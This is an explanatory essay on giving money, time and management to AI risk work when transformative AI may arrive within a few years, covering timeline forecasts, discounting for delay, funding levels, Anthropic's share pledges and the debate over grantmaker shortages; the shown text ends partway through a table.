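# Indirect support for AI risk work when transformative AI may be a few years away

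## What is indirect support, and why does a short timeline change it?

Indirect support for AI risk work means providing money, time, staff or management to people who are trying to prevent catastrophes from advanced AI. AI risk work covers technical research (for example, on how to make AI systems do what their developers intend), policy work and advocacy. People who do any of these are doing direct work. People who pay a researcher's salary, keep a research group's accounts or cover a professor's teaching for a term support it indirectly, and how much good they do depends on what the people they support achieve.

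That dependence adds delay, which matters a great deal to anyone who expects transformative AI soon. Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and the pace of technology about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. A short timeline is the expectation that it will arrive within about five years. Some kinds of indirect support take effect within weeks and others need most of those five years, so a supporter with a short timeline may rank them very differently from one who expects transformative AI to take decades.

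### The main forms of support

Donating is the simplest form of indirect support. Earning to give means choosing or keeping a well-paid job in order to donate a large part of the income. For example, a software engineer who could retrain as a safety researcher is earning to give if she keeps her job so that she can donate 40% of her salary. A colleague who also donates, but would have had the same job anyway, is not earning to give.

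Money can also buy time for people who already do the research. At universities, the standard way to do this is a teaching buyout, a payment that releases an academic from teaching a course. Other supporters give their own time. Research managers plan, coach and unblock other people's projects, and operations staff handle hiring, accounts, visas and offices. The line between direct and indirect work blurs here, since a good research manager will often suggest the next experiment. Still others train newcomers through courses, fellowships and mentoring, which produces nothing until the trainees are good enough to contribute.

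Large donors usually rely on grantmakers to find, assess and approve at least some of their projects. Many individual donors in the United States use a donor-advised fund, a charitable account that lets them take the tax deduction when they contribute and recommend grants later, with no minimum yearly payout. US donors can deduct gifts to a 501(c)(3) nonprofit, which may do only limited lobbying, but not gifts to a 501(c)(4), which may lobby freely.

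Any of these contributions can look bigger than it is, so people in this field talk about counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens with a contribution and what would have happened without it. If a donor gives a research group $50,000 that a foundation would otherwise have given three months later, the donor's impact is getting the group the money three months earlier, plus whatever the foundation now does with its own $50,000.

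### Where the advice came from

Earning to give came out of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Career advisers in the movement made the idea widely known in the early 2010s. In the standard example, a graduate went into finance and paid for malaria nets throughout their career. The plan was not urgent, because malaria nets would still be worth buying thirty years later.

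The 2020 blog post *Engaging Seriously with Short Timelines* was an early attempt to write career and money advice for a short timeline. It assumed that variants of existing deep learning methods could produce transformative AI, and urged people with the necessary skills to start immediately on safety techniques that developers could quickly apply to neural networks. Its advice for others was "Get capital while you can". The author reasoned that money converts quickly into other resources at a critical moment, while the market value of a person's skills might fall. The post therefore advised anyone with a lucrative job in finance or technology to focus on making money and live frugally, and said that going back to school "is a bad idea".

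The capital was for the reader's own later use, and the post doesn't advise donating it. That makes the post a slightly odd precedent for earning to give on a short timeline, but both assume that cash stays flexible in a way that a half-finished degree doesn't. One commenter found the suggestion puzzling, arguing that money becomes increasingly worthless once things get crazy enough. The commenter reasoned that if AIs are working towards profit by then, people are probably doomed, and if the AIs are being nice, people won't need money. This objection applies much more to hoarding money than to earning it and spending it early.

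By 2025 similar thinking had reached the movement's mainstream. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours (2025) announced that it would focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely AI that matches people at most mental work, because it thought AGI by 2030 was plausible. It suggested that readers in any field consider whether to "shorten your impact-payoff horizons", that is, prefer plans that do good sooner.

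### What "a few years" means in late 2026

Forecasters disagree by a decade or more, partly because they forecast different things. Some of the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027. By this they roughly mean the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

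These numbers changed a lot in a short time. In August the most bullish member of the group, Daniel Kokotajlo, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%. Then METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI itself accounted for most of the speed-up. In the group's model, the chance of an acceleration that large by November had been less than 4%. The group explained in its previous update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), that its forecasts assume progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. Supporters who expect governments or companies to slow progress would therefore expect later dates.

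Others who take the same evidence seriously give somewhat later dates. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees with the direction of the update but thinks the odds of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 are a little under even. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports an exchange between Kokotajlo and the more sceptical Ege Erdil about whether an intelligence explosion (very fast progress driven by AI systems doing AI research) would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo thinks this is more than 50% likely and Erdil about 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the median in mid-2026 for the public announcement of the first general AI system was November 2030, and the middle half of the distribution ran from March 2028 to October 2036.

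By contrast, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May, reports a median expert forecast of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100. The survey uses a demanding definition of AGI: an AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every desk occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

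There is some reason to discount the later dates. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, checked 18 months of predictions against events. He found that superforecasters (people with the best records at geopolitical prediction) and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. In December 2024 the median AI researcher in a large survey expected AI to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics in about 2054, and OpenAI published an AI-found solution to one of those problems in September 2026. But the experts' 2050 date is about AI doing people's jobs, and most of the misses Todd lists concern benchmarks, mathematics and company revenue. Most forecasters were right that GDP and employment would barely move.

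### What a delay costs

The payoff delay of a contribution is the time between making it and its first useful effect. Pricing that delay takes one small calculation. Let h be the chance, each year, that it becomes too late to help. The chance of getting through one year with help still possible is 1 − h, the chance of getting through two is (1 − h) × (1 − h), and so on. A benefit that arrives after d years therefore keeps this share of its value:

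(1 − h)^d

At h = 25%, 75% of the value remains after a one-year delay, 42% after a three-year delay, and 24% after a five-year doctorate. At h = 10%, the figures are 90%, 73%, and 59%.

By the same numbers, if h = 25%, a benefit three years away must be about 2.4 times as large as one available today to be worth as much, but only 1.4 times as large if h = 10%.

The formula also applies to a stream of benefits, such as the output of a new hire. At h = 25%, a researcher who is useful from today gets an average of three full years of work before the deadline. One who becomes useful in three years gets an average of about 1.3, because the deadline comes first more than half the time.

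Someone who treats a forecast event as the deadline can get a rough yearly figure for h by dividing the event's forecast probability by the number of years the forecast covers.

| Event treated as the deadline | Yearly chance (h) | Kept after 1 year | Kept after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that can automate all white-collar work, Lifland and colleagues | 31–60% | 40–69% | 6–32% |
| AIs better than any expert after an intelligence explosion, Kokotajlo in Patel | over 28% | under 72% | under 37% |
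| The same event, Erdil in Patel | 10% | 90% | 73% |
| First general AI system, Metaculus | 15% | 85% | 61% |
| AGI, median expert, Forecasting Research Institute | 2% | 98% | 94% |

Erdil's and Kokotajlo's estimates are close to the 10% and 25% used above, so those two values are reasonable ones to use. At the survey experts' 2%, delay hardly matters, and a supporter who shares their view can mostly ignore it.

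None of these events quite means that it is too late to help, though. Mowshowitz lists half a dozen things people mean by a timeline, from the first AI with some particular capability to the death of everyone. His "point of no return", after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, is the one that fits the formula. He thinks humanity could pass it in 2027 but probably won't.

The value of h can depend as much on which event is forecast as on who forecasts it. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, thinks there is a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down, according to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports his much lower estimate for an actual takeover. His views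 from a single month therefore support an h of either 33% or 10%. The lower number is probably the better guide for a donor, because there may still be useful work to fund after an AI becomes able to seize power but before it does so. It could also be too low, if the chance to change course disappears before any takeover is visible.

The formula assumes that h is the same every year, but h can easily vary by year. Someone who estimates h at 10% for the first year and 40% for the second multiplies 0.9 by 0.6 and finds that a two-year delay keeps 54%.

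It also assumes that help keeps its full value until the deadline and has none afterwards, which is harder to defend. Some people deny that the arrival of transformative AI is a deadline for giving at all. For research specifically, Vladimir Nesov points out in the LessWrong post *Short Timelines don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* that people could hand an unfinished research agenda to the first capable AI researchers, giving them a better starting point. Work with a long payoff delay might keep some of its value that way.

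If a contribution is still worth a fraction r of its full value after the deadline, the share it keeps is r + (1 − r)(1 − h)^d. With h = 25%, a three-year delay and r = 30%, that share is 60%, compared with 42% under the plain formula. Nobody has measured r. It is presumably higher for a written-up research agenda than for a half-trained recruit, and close to zero for everything if the deadline is an AI takeover.

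The formula also does not show whether supporters should give short timelines the most weight in their plans. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) questions whether they should.

Indirect support is especially vulnerable to this because its delays add up. Suppose an engineer saves for a year before donating. A grantmaker then takes six months to choose a project, the project takes six months to hire someone, and the new hire needs a year to become useful. Each step is reasonable on its own, but together they take three years, and at h = 25% the donation loses more than half its value before anyone uses it for research. If the same engineer gives this month's salary to a group whose experienced researcher can start in three months, the donation keeps 93% of its value.

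## Should supporters plan for transformative AI arriving soon or later?

A donor who thinks transformative AI will probably take ten years can still have good reason to spend most of her money as if it will take two. The weight she should give a timeline depends on how likely it is and on her leverage, meaning how much her effort would achieve if that timeline turned out to be true:

weight = probability × leverage

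Suppose a supporter gives transformative AI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 and a 70% chance of arriving around 2035. She can fund one of two projects. The first would lower the chance of a catastrophe by three in a million, but only if AI arrives early. The second would lower it by one in a million, but only if AI arrives late. On average, the first lowers the chance by 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 in a million and the second by 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 in a million, so she should fund the first even though it will probably have no effect. She should fund the second instead if the first's reduction when AI arrives early is less than about 2.3 times the second's when AI arrives late.

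In *Timelines to what?* (2026), Trevor Levin of Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, gives a fuller version. He asks when people will make the most important decisions about AI, since some of those decisions come well before or after any particular technical milestone. His probabilities are rough figures from AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt.

| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Weight |
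|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

Each weight is the product of the two columns before it, scaled so that the weights add up to 100%. The years before 2029 go from the smallest share to the largest.

Levin's leverage figures are guesses adapted from an internal 2024 survey that asked a slightly different question, and he admits they could be totally wrong. But his conclusion would hold even if the difference in leverage were much smaller than a factor of three. He gives the example of a student who spends 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy, which makes her 40% more effective each year until the end of 2036 and makes no difference after that. By his weights, enrolling reduces her impact by about a quarter. She would break even if leverage before 2029 were only 1.2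 times what it is in the following eight years.

Some people's forecasts have moved earlier since Levin published this in June. For example, Mowshowitz reports that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, though Mowshowitz also found plenty of sceptics. If someone has raised the 15% share to 30% and shrunk the other shares to match, the degree breaks even only if leverage before 2029 is about half what it is afterwards.

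### Why short timelines might offer more leverage

The usual argument for planning for an early arrival is that fewer people will be ready. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, most governments and foundations will have had little time to take the risk seriously, so the people already working on it will make up a large share of the total effort. Takeover risk (the risk that AI systems seize control from humans) is probably also higher if transformative AI arrives soon, so there is more risk to reduce.

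Short timelines are easier to plan for, too. Levin says that people planning for a short timeline probably know which companies will build the AI, roughly how they will build it, and which politicians will be in charge. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord describes how different the world could be if transformative AI arrives later. By 2035 the US will be two presidential terms further on, China may lead in chips, and today's leading AI companies may have gone out of business. That is nine years after he wrote, and nine years before he wrote there were no large language models.

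In *What timelines to act on*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Delaney also argues that someone who wrongly prepares for an early arrival has time to make a new plan, unlike someone who wrongly prepares for a late one. This argument is weaker for work like building a movement, which nobody can rush at the end.

Delaney's other argument depends on how likely a person thinks an AI catastrophe is. If catastrophe is unlikely overall, most of the risk is probably in scenarios where AI arrives unusually early, so supporters should plan for those. A person who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain may reach the opposite conclusion. In their view, humanity survives mostly in futures where AI takes a long time to arrive, and extra effort might make the difference there. Two people with the same forecast of when AI will arrive could therefore reasonably plan for different dates.

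### Forethought's case for looking further ahead

In their analysis for Forethought, Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor accept that short timelines are more neglected and carry more takeover risk, but they think several other factors also matter. To weigh these factors, they compare three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

| Consideration | Timelines it favours | Forethought's reasoning |
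|---|---|---|
| Neglect | Short | Governments and other funders have less time to act, so more good projects go undone |
| Takeover risk | Short | Faster progress makes takeover more likely, so there is more risk to remove |
| Influence | Short | People worried about AI risk have close ties to today's leading companies |
| Resources | Long | Money and the number of researchers can keep growing |
| Ways to spend | Long | New organisations have time to grow, and donors may be able to pay for AI labour |
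| Understanding | Long | Research gets 8 to 18 more years to find better approaches |
| Value of a future without takeover | Medium | Power is less concentrated than on short timelines, and authoritarian states have less influence than on long ones |

MacAskill and Taylor put the effective altruism movement's historical growth at 10–25% a year, which would multiply its resources by between two and six over the eight years from 2027 to 2035. The top of that range is less reliable. According to a footnote in the forum copy of the essay, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, committed money grew 24% a year only after subtracting $16.5 billion from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that later collapsed. The movement can't count on steady growth when it lost that much expected money so quickly.

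The last row of the table is the least familiar. Preventing a takeover is only as valuable as the future that it saves, so Forethought multiplies the two:

benefit = reduction in the chance of takeover × value of the future without a takeover

Taylor estimates that the future is worth 29% more if AI research is automated in 2035 rather than 2027, and MacAskill estimates 54% more. They think the main problem with a very early date is that a handful of people could end up controlling nearly everything.

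This adjustment changes the answer in the donor's example above. If we treat 2028 as roughly 2027, her early project still scores 0.9. Her later project rises from 0.7 to 0.9 with Taylor's figure, which makes the two equal, and to 1.08 with MacAskill's, which puts the later project ahead. But Levin's student should still skip the degree, because the adjustment only cuts her early leverage from 3 to about 2.

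MacAskill and Taylor have little confidence in these numbers. They call the essay a rough research note and describe many of their inputs as "illegible guesses". They also say they could easily have rated the short timeline's future highest if they had done the exercise on another day. For 2027, Taylor gives a 21% chance of a near-best future if there is no takeover, and MacAskill gives about 4%. They still agree on the order of the dates, which is slightly reassuring, but they worked on the problem together, so this is not much of a check. They consider their main contribution to be the idea that the calculation should include the value of the future at all.

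Their advice depends on what a person has to offer. They find it plausible that researchers and policy people who can start direct work immediately should focus on short timelines. They think funders should plan for transformative AI arriving closer to 2035, because on a short timeline there will probably be more money than people able to use it well. For work that tries to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing a coup by people who control powerful AI, they tentatively suggest planning for 2045.

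Most indirect supporters fall somewhere between these groups. MacAskill and Taylor are discussing how hard it is to spend tens of billions of dollars quickly, which isn't a problem for someone giving $10,000. Still, if large funders have run out of good projects to fund, an extra $10,000 may just replace some of their money. An operations manager who can start next month looks more like a direct worker in this respect, since she is part of the scarce labour.

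The advice is also from January 2026, when the end of 2027 was almost two years away. It is now about a year away, and Lifland and colleagues treat a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 as the likely outcome. This raises the probability of the short timeline but leaves less time for supporters' help to have any effect, so slow forms of help have less leverage. If the timeline is short enough, supporters have more reason to fund existing researchers than to train new ones faster.

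### Which support suits which timeline?

Delaney sorts direct work by the timelines it suits. Policy work inside AI companies can matter even if timelines are very short. US government policy matters on nearly all timelines, while policy in China and middle powers matters more on medium and long ones. Building one's own career and growing the AI safety community also suit medium and long timelines.

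Most kinds of indirect support resemble something on this list. Training courses and fellowships grow the community, so they generally suit longer timelines. Operations staff and research managers suit short timelines if they join a group that is already doing useful work and can help it within months. Freeing up a professor whose safety project is already under way also suits short timelines.

Whether a donation suits short or long timelines depends on what it funds. A grant to an established US policy group is reasonable on almost any timeline, while a grant to build up AI safety research in China makes sense mostly if transformative AI arrives later. Forethought notes that backing candidates for state or junior national office is more valuable when they have time to move up. For people earning to give, donating from a current salary can help this year, but retraining for a better-paid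 job in 2031 is useful only if there is still something worthwhile to fund by then.

Someone who is unsure could follow Delaney, who thinks the arguments for short timelines are a bit stronger and suggests planning for roughly the 30th percentile, the date by which they see a 30% chance that transformative AI will have arrived. For someone who puts the yearly chance at 10%, that date is 3.4 years away and the median is 6.6. At 25% a year, the figures are 1.2 and 2.4 years. He adds that people should specialise, with those in key jobs at AI companies and in government preparing for very short timelines and high-school students for longer ones.

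Ord is more worried that people will neglect slow projects. He recommends that governments and universities do more to prepare for an early arrival, but suspects that the AI safety community may already be doing more than enough. For example, a book might take five years to have an effect. He thinks there is a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI will arrive first, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. (If the chance were 25% each year, it would keep only 24%.) When a person's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, he guesses that it is still the best about half the time once they account for AI timelines.

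Ord himself has had great success with one slow form of indirect support. In 2009 he and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. Skipping this and only donating his own salary would have been a mistake. But the project had 17 years to grow, and Ord chose the example knowing that it had worked.

It is hard to say whether the field as a whole leans too far towards short timelines. Levin suspects its current mix of work is not far from what his weights imply. Delaney thinks it would be interesting to analyse how much effort goes to each timeline, which would help donors find gaps.

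### Do people change plans too readily?

Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in frontier AI development. In *Enough about AI timelines* (2025), she complains that people drop projects that might peak in 2029 and then spend months looking for a faster project, which usually turns out to be worse. She says they do this because they treat their median forecast for transformative AI as a deadline for finishing, ignoring what the project would achieve along the way and the good chance that AI arrives after the median. She would rather people choose work that is worth doing under many forecasts, such as campaigning for a pause.

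She is right about only some projects. A project might produce 1 unit of useful work in 2027, 2 in 2028 and 4 in 2029. Its manager could instead spend the first half of 2027 searching for a new project that produces work at a constant rate from July. Suppose a year's work counts only if it is not too late to help by the end of that year. If the chance of it becoming too late is 10% each year, the new project must produce at least 2.7 units a year to justify the switch. If the chance is 50%, it must still produce at least 2.4. The forecast hardly affects this decision because the old project produces useful work every year.

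But if the old project would produce all 7 units in 2029, the new one has to produce 2.6 units a year in the first case and only 1.4 in the second. A training scheme whose first graduates finish in 2029 follows this pattern, so its supporters do need to consider forecasts.

Alex Lintz made nearly the opposite case about ten weeks before Elmore, in *The Game Board has been Flipped* (2025). Lintz argued that shorter timelines, Donald Trump's return to the presidency and the success of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, among other things, had made many AI governance strategies obsolete. In Lintz's view, people should heavily discount plans that take several years and be able to explain how their work would help within a few years. Lintz added that even a 30% chance of AGI in under four years could be enough to make that timeline a top priority.

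Some commenters replied to Elmore that even if the needed policies stay the same, the arrival date affects who will be in office to pass them, and so which party to build relationships with.

This is a good reason to pay attention to forecasts, but plans that closely follow current events can go out of date quickly too. In January 2025 Lintz thought appealing to the American left looked less promising in the near term, and gave Democrats a 20% chance of winning the Senate in 2026. They won both houses of Congress that November. Lintz had warned against alienating the left, and anyone who ignored the warning now has relationships to repair.

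Supporters also differ in how easily they can change course. A monthly donor can respond to a new forecast in an afternoon. A research manager who quits to find something more urgent loses months of work, and her team loses time replacing her, so she should wait for a much bigger change in the forecast before leaving.

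## Is AI risk work still short of money?

How much a donation achieves also depends on how much money the field already has. Donors gave around $9 million to AI safety work in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. In 2025 Coefficient Giving alone gave over $400 million, and it plans to spend over $1 billion in 2026. Even counting only Coefficient Giving's money in 2025, funding grew by about 60% a year from 2017 to 2025.

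The 2025 figure isn't public. Coefficient, the main funder of 80,000 Hours, shared it with the page's author, a former Coefficient employee. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, described the plan for 2026 in a public post on the Effective Altruism Forum in May, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026). He expected about $1 billion in AI grants this year from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, plus more from dozens of other donors whom Coefficient advises.

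Nobody keeps a complete record of the field's funding, but 80,000 Hours guesses that philanthropists had given less than $5 billion in total to AI safety by mid-2026. The guess is based on Coefficient, by far the largest AI safety funder, which had given over $6 billion to all causes, more than half of it to causes other than AI. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, puts Coefficient's total at more than $8 billion, so the guess might be a little low. On either figure, a large part of all the money donors have ever given to AI safety is arriving this year.

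Opinion on whether the field needs money has already changed twice. In 2021 Benjamin Todd argued that effective altruism had a funding overhang, meaning more money than people able to use it well. Committed money had grown about 37% a year since 2015, while the number of people in the movement had grown only about 14% a year. Then markets fell, FTX collapsed in late 2022, and much of the money disappeared. Some people had already quit well-paid jobs to start safety organisations, counting on that money. By 2023 the number of AI safety researchers was growing about 30% a year, funding had stayed roughly flat for two years, and people in the field argued that alignment grantmaking was limited by funding. They were probably right then, but their argument is a poor guide to 2026, when the largest funder plans to spend more than twice what it spent the year before.

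An organisation can still be short of money in a well-funded field, because so much of the funding comes from one source. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that Coefficient supplied well over half of all AI safety funding through 2024. In early 2025, many organisations got roughly 80% of their budgets from it. If Coefficient's staff doubt such a group's plans, or Good Ventures stops funding the group's area (as it has with several others), the group loses most of its budget at once.

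### What does Anthropic's stock market listing add?

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, began trading on the stock market on 19 November 2026 after selling shares at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Its founders and many of its staff have promised to give away much of their stock. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) examines the detailed terms of these promises.

Anthropic's own largest promise is the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which holds 5% of the company's shares. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises 50% above a baseline. The baseline is reportedly the $83 offer price, so the first addition could come at about $124.50 a share.

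Employees are the second source. About half take part in a share-donation programme, and the company adds up to three shares for every one they pledge. At $95 a share, the employees' pledges were worth an estimated $23 billion and the company's match about $53 billion.

The seven co-founders have also pledged 80% of their own equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price. But the pledges are not binding. Anthropic calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent in its securities filing, and the founders have not decided when they will give, how much, or to whom.

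| Source | Value at $87.64 a share (23 November) | When it can move |
|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | Anthropic has announced no timetable |
| Employees' pledges and the company match | $70 billion | Spring 2027 for most of the employees' shares |
| Founders' pledge | $118 billion | Some from about May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |

These sums total about $262 billion. Anthropic says the fund and the earlier pledges commit roughly 20% of its shares, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026).

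The dates in the last column depend on lockups, which stop insiders from selling for a time after a listing. Most holders face a lockup of up to 180 days, which would end on 17 May 2027, or sooner if Anthropic reports its first-quarter results before then. The founders' lockup lasts up to a year, though they can sell some shares after about 180 days.

Everything in the table is stock, so its value can change a lot before anyone gives it away. The fund, the employees' pledges and the match were together worth about $156 billion on the first day of trading and $144 billion four days later. Unlike FTX, Anthropic is a listed company with real revenue, but anyone who starts an organisation now, counting on this money to pay for its third year, is taking a similar kind of risk.

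### How much of it will reach AI risk work?

Very little of the $262 billion is available today. Anthropic has also made smaller commitments: $200 million to study and address AI's effects on the labour market, $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers at nonprofits to help them use AI, and $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area. Of its smaller commitments, the $40 million it has given this year to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, most clearly pays for AI risk work. That is policy spending rather than charity, and it equals about 4% of what Coefficient plans to spend on AI in 2026.

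The Public Benefit Fund may not add much either. Anthropic says its safety and interpretability research has commercial value as well as public benefit, so it will keep that work inside the company. Its main example of a possible use for the fund is helping workers displaced by AI. It has also ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. The fund could still make large donations to safety nonprofits, and Anthropic mentions nonprofits as a possibility, but until it names recipients, a careful planner should probably count this $74 billion as zero.

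The employees are a more likely source of money. 80,000 Hours thinks hundreds of people at Anthropic and OpenAI are concerned about AI safety. But they could also give to other causes, and Pollard found that global poverty and animal welfare charities were preparing for the same donors. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has spent months working out how to grow faster. Some people who want to halt frontier AI development also worry that Anthropic's staff will favour technical research over campaigns against companies like their employer.

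Donations may also arrive slowly. Many employees are likely to use donor-advised funds, which have no payout deadline, so shares donated in 2027 might not fund a research group until 2035. Americans had over $326 billion in such accounts in fiscal year 2024, and more than a third of accounts make no grants in a typical year. Adam Nash told Pollard he expects young AI workers to give more quickly than earlier donors did, though he runs the donor-advised fund company Daffy and has an obvious interest in saying so. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, also expects more urgency this time, even though he finds that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

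If the employees' pledges and the match deliver the full $70 billion, donors spread it evenly over ten years, and a tenth goes to AI risk work, that work would get $700 million a year, less than Coefficient plans to spend this year. If the first of this money reaches a working group 18 months from now, it keeps 65% of its value at h = 25% and 85% at h = 10%, where h is the yearly chance that it becomes too late to help.

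Nan Ransohoff, who heads public goods at the payments company Stripe, has a much larger estimate. She estimates that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could together give $37–100 billion a year, across all causes, once Anthropic and OpenAI are both public. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) puts the foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI at about $130 billion, while 80,000 Hours says the foundation controls hundreds of billions.

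Ransohoff's figures are rough and describe what donors intend to give, but even a small share of her low figure, $37 billion, would change the field. If 3% of it went to AI risk work, that would be $1.1 billion a year, about the same as Coefficient's whole AI budget for 2026. Reaching $5 billion a year, which 80,000 Hours treats as possible, would take 5% of her high figure or nearly 14% of her low one.

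AI risk work will probably have considerably more money in 2028 than it has now, but it is much less clear that the money will arrive in time to help if transformative AI is only a few years away.

### Are grantmakers scarcer than money?

Kumar Garg, whose nonprofit matches funders with scientific projects, told Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". A foundation with $100 million needs somebody to find projects, judge the plans, call people who have worked with the applicants, and write a case that will persuade whoever signs off. 80,000 Hours reports that AI safety grantmakers do less formal cost-effectiveness analysis than those in some other causes, and mostly rely on rules of thumb, conversations with peers and the results of similar grants.

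Muehlhauser thinks this labour is now the scarce input. He estimates that a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient would move over $30 million in the first year, and plausibly over $100 million. Without that hire, he writes, the money would usually "just sit in an account for another year". He adds that when a strong candidate turns Coefficient down, it usually ends up with one fewer grantmaker, because there is often nobody else it is willing to hire.

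The best evidence for his view is what happened when Coefficient did hire. Its technical AI safety team granted about $40 million in 2024. Over the following year the team tripled, and in 2025 it granted over $140 million. By the team's judgement, a typical dollar did about as much good as before. If a shortage of good projects had been the limit, the larger team should have had to fund worse ones.

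That is decent evidence, but it has two weaknesses. Coefficient had also decided that it was spending too slowly, and that decision may have led to both the hiring and the extra grants. The quality of the new grants was also judged by the people who made them, and many of the grants are too recent for anyone to know how they turned out.

If Muehlhauser is right, a good grantmaker is worth a lot when timelines are short. If $30 million, his low figure, would otherwise wait a year, then at h = 25% the wait would destroy a quarter of its value, and the new hire would save the equivalent of $7.5 million in grants. At h = 10%, the saving would be $3 million. Some opportunities also disappear entirely. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient, told 80,000 Hours about two researchers who were leaving a major AI company and started a new organisation with Coefficient's seed money. Both had other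 offers, and she thinks the grant probably wouldn't have happened if Coefficient had moved more slowly.

Several commenters on Muehlhauser's post doubted that there is a shortage. One estimated that about 1,400 people work full-time on AI safety and about 50 are full-time grantmakers, or 28 people per grantmaker. If the average organisation has ten people, each grantmaker would have about three organisations to look after. That doesn't seem like too much work, especially since many grants are renewals and many safety researchers work at companies that don't need grants.

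A Coefficient grantmaker replied that 1,400 is probably too low and that the ratio is the wrong measure. The grantmaker argued that much of the job is drawing new people into the field, so the size of the existing workforce is a poor guide to how many grantmakers the field needs. The first commenter was unconvinced, because nearly everyone on Earth is a potential recruit and by that standard there could never be enough grantmakers.

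Another commenter made the better objection that more people to read applications won't help much if money is plentiful and strong applicants are rare. More grantmakers are useful only if they can get good projects started, for example by spotting a gap, recruiting a founder and helping to set up the new organisation. Coefficient has moved its staff towards this kind of work as its timelines have shortened, and closed one of its open calls for proposals to free up time. Muehlhauser says the approach has had "strong success", but admits that founders are a bottleneck.

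The commenter reasonably wanted more evidence than that. 80,000 Hours gives one example in some detail. Julian Hazell, then a grantmaker at Coefficient, suggested that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy start a fellowship to teach practical policy skills, and Coefficient paid for it. The institute had already considered the idea, so Hazell may only have made it happen sooner. Starting sooner matters a lot on a short timeline, but one example picked by the grantmaker himself can't show how often such suggestions work.

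In May Muehlhauser said Coefficient had extended the deadline for its hiring round because it hadn't received enough applications. A rejected applicant later posted an email in which Coefficient mentioned over 1,500 applications, and some readers concluded that the shortage was imaginary. But most of the 1,500 might have made poor grantmakers, and Coefficient presumably knows more about this than the people it rejected. Still, Muehlhauser says Coefficient leaves posts empty when too few applicants meet its bar, partly because managers have little time to supervise weaker hires. If the alternative really is leaving tens of millions of dollars unspent, this bar looks too high, or Coefficient should be hiring managers first.

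### Could existing organisations spend more today?

The sharpest challenge came from the blogger Scott Alexander. He asked Hazell why charities couldn't hire some of the many bright young people who want to work for them. Hazell answered that grantmakers need to be fairly senior, with perhaps six or more years of work experience. Alexander then said that Coefficient should tell applicants this plainly, and that he no longer urged suitable friends to apply for jobs like these.

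He then questioned whether the shortage was real. Off the top of his head, he named five organisations that he thought could each use an extra $10 million well, even by Coefficient's standards: Palisade and Apollo, which study dangerous behaviour in AI models; METR; MATS, which trains safety researchers; and Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI. If they could, he didn't see why more grantmakers were needed before the money could be given out.

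He also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which hires people for a month or two to give away millions of dollars. He has been one of these grantmakers, who mostly pick groups that seem good and short of money. He argued that either this works and Coefficient could do it too, or it is harmful and the fund should stop.

Muehlhauser, who posts as lukeprog, disagreed with Hazell about experience. He said some specialist and senior roles need years of it, but he had hired several people, including Hazell, straight out of university, and they were soon directing large sums. He then gave four reasons why a group that Coefficient likes might still have room for more money.

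| Muehlhauser's reason | What another donor's dollar would do |
|---|---|
| The group wants a wider range of funders, and money from elsewhere is scarcer than Coefficient's | Make the group less dependent on Coefficient |
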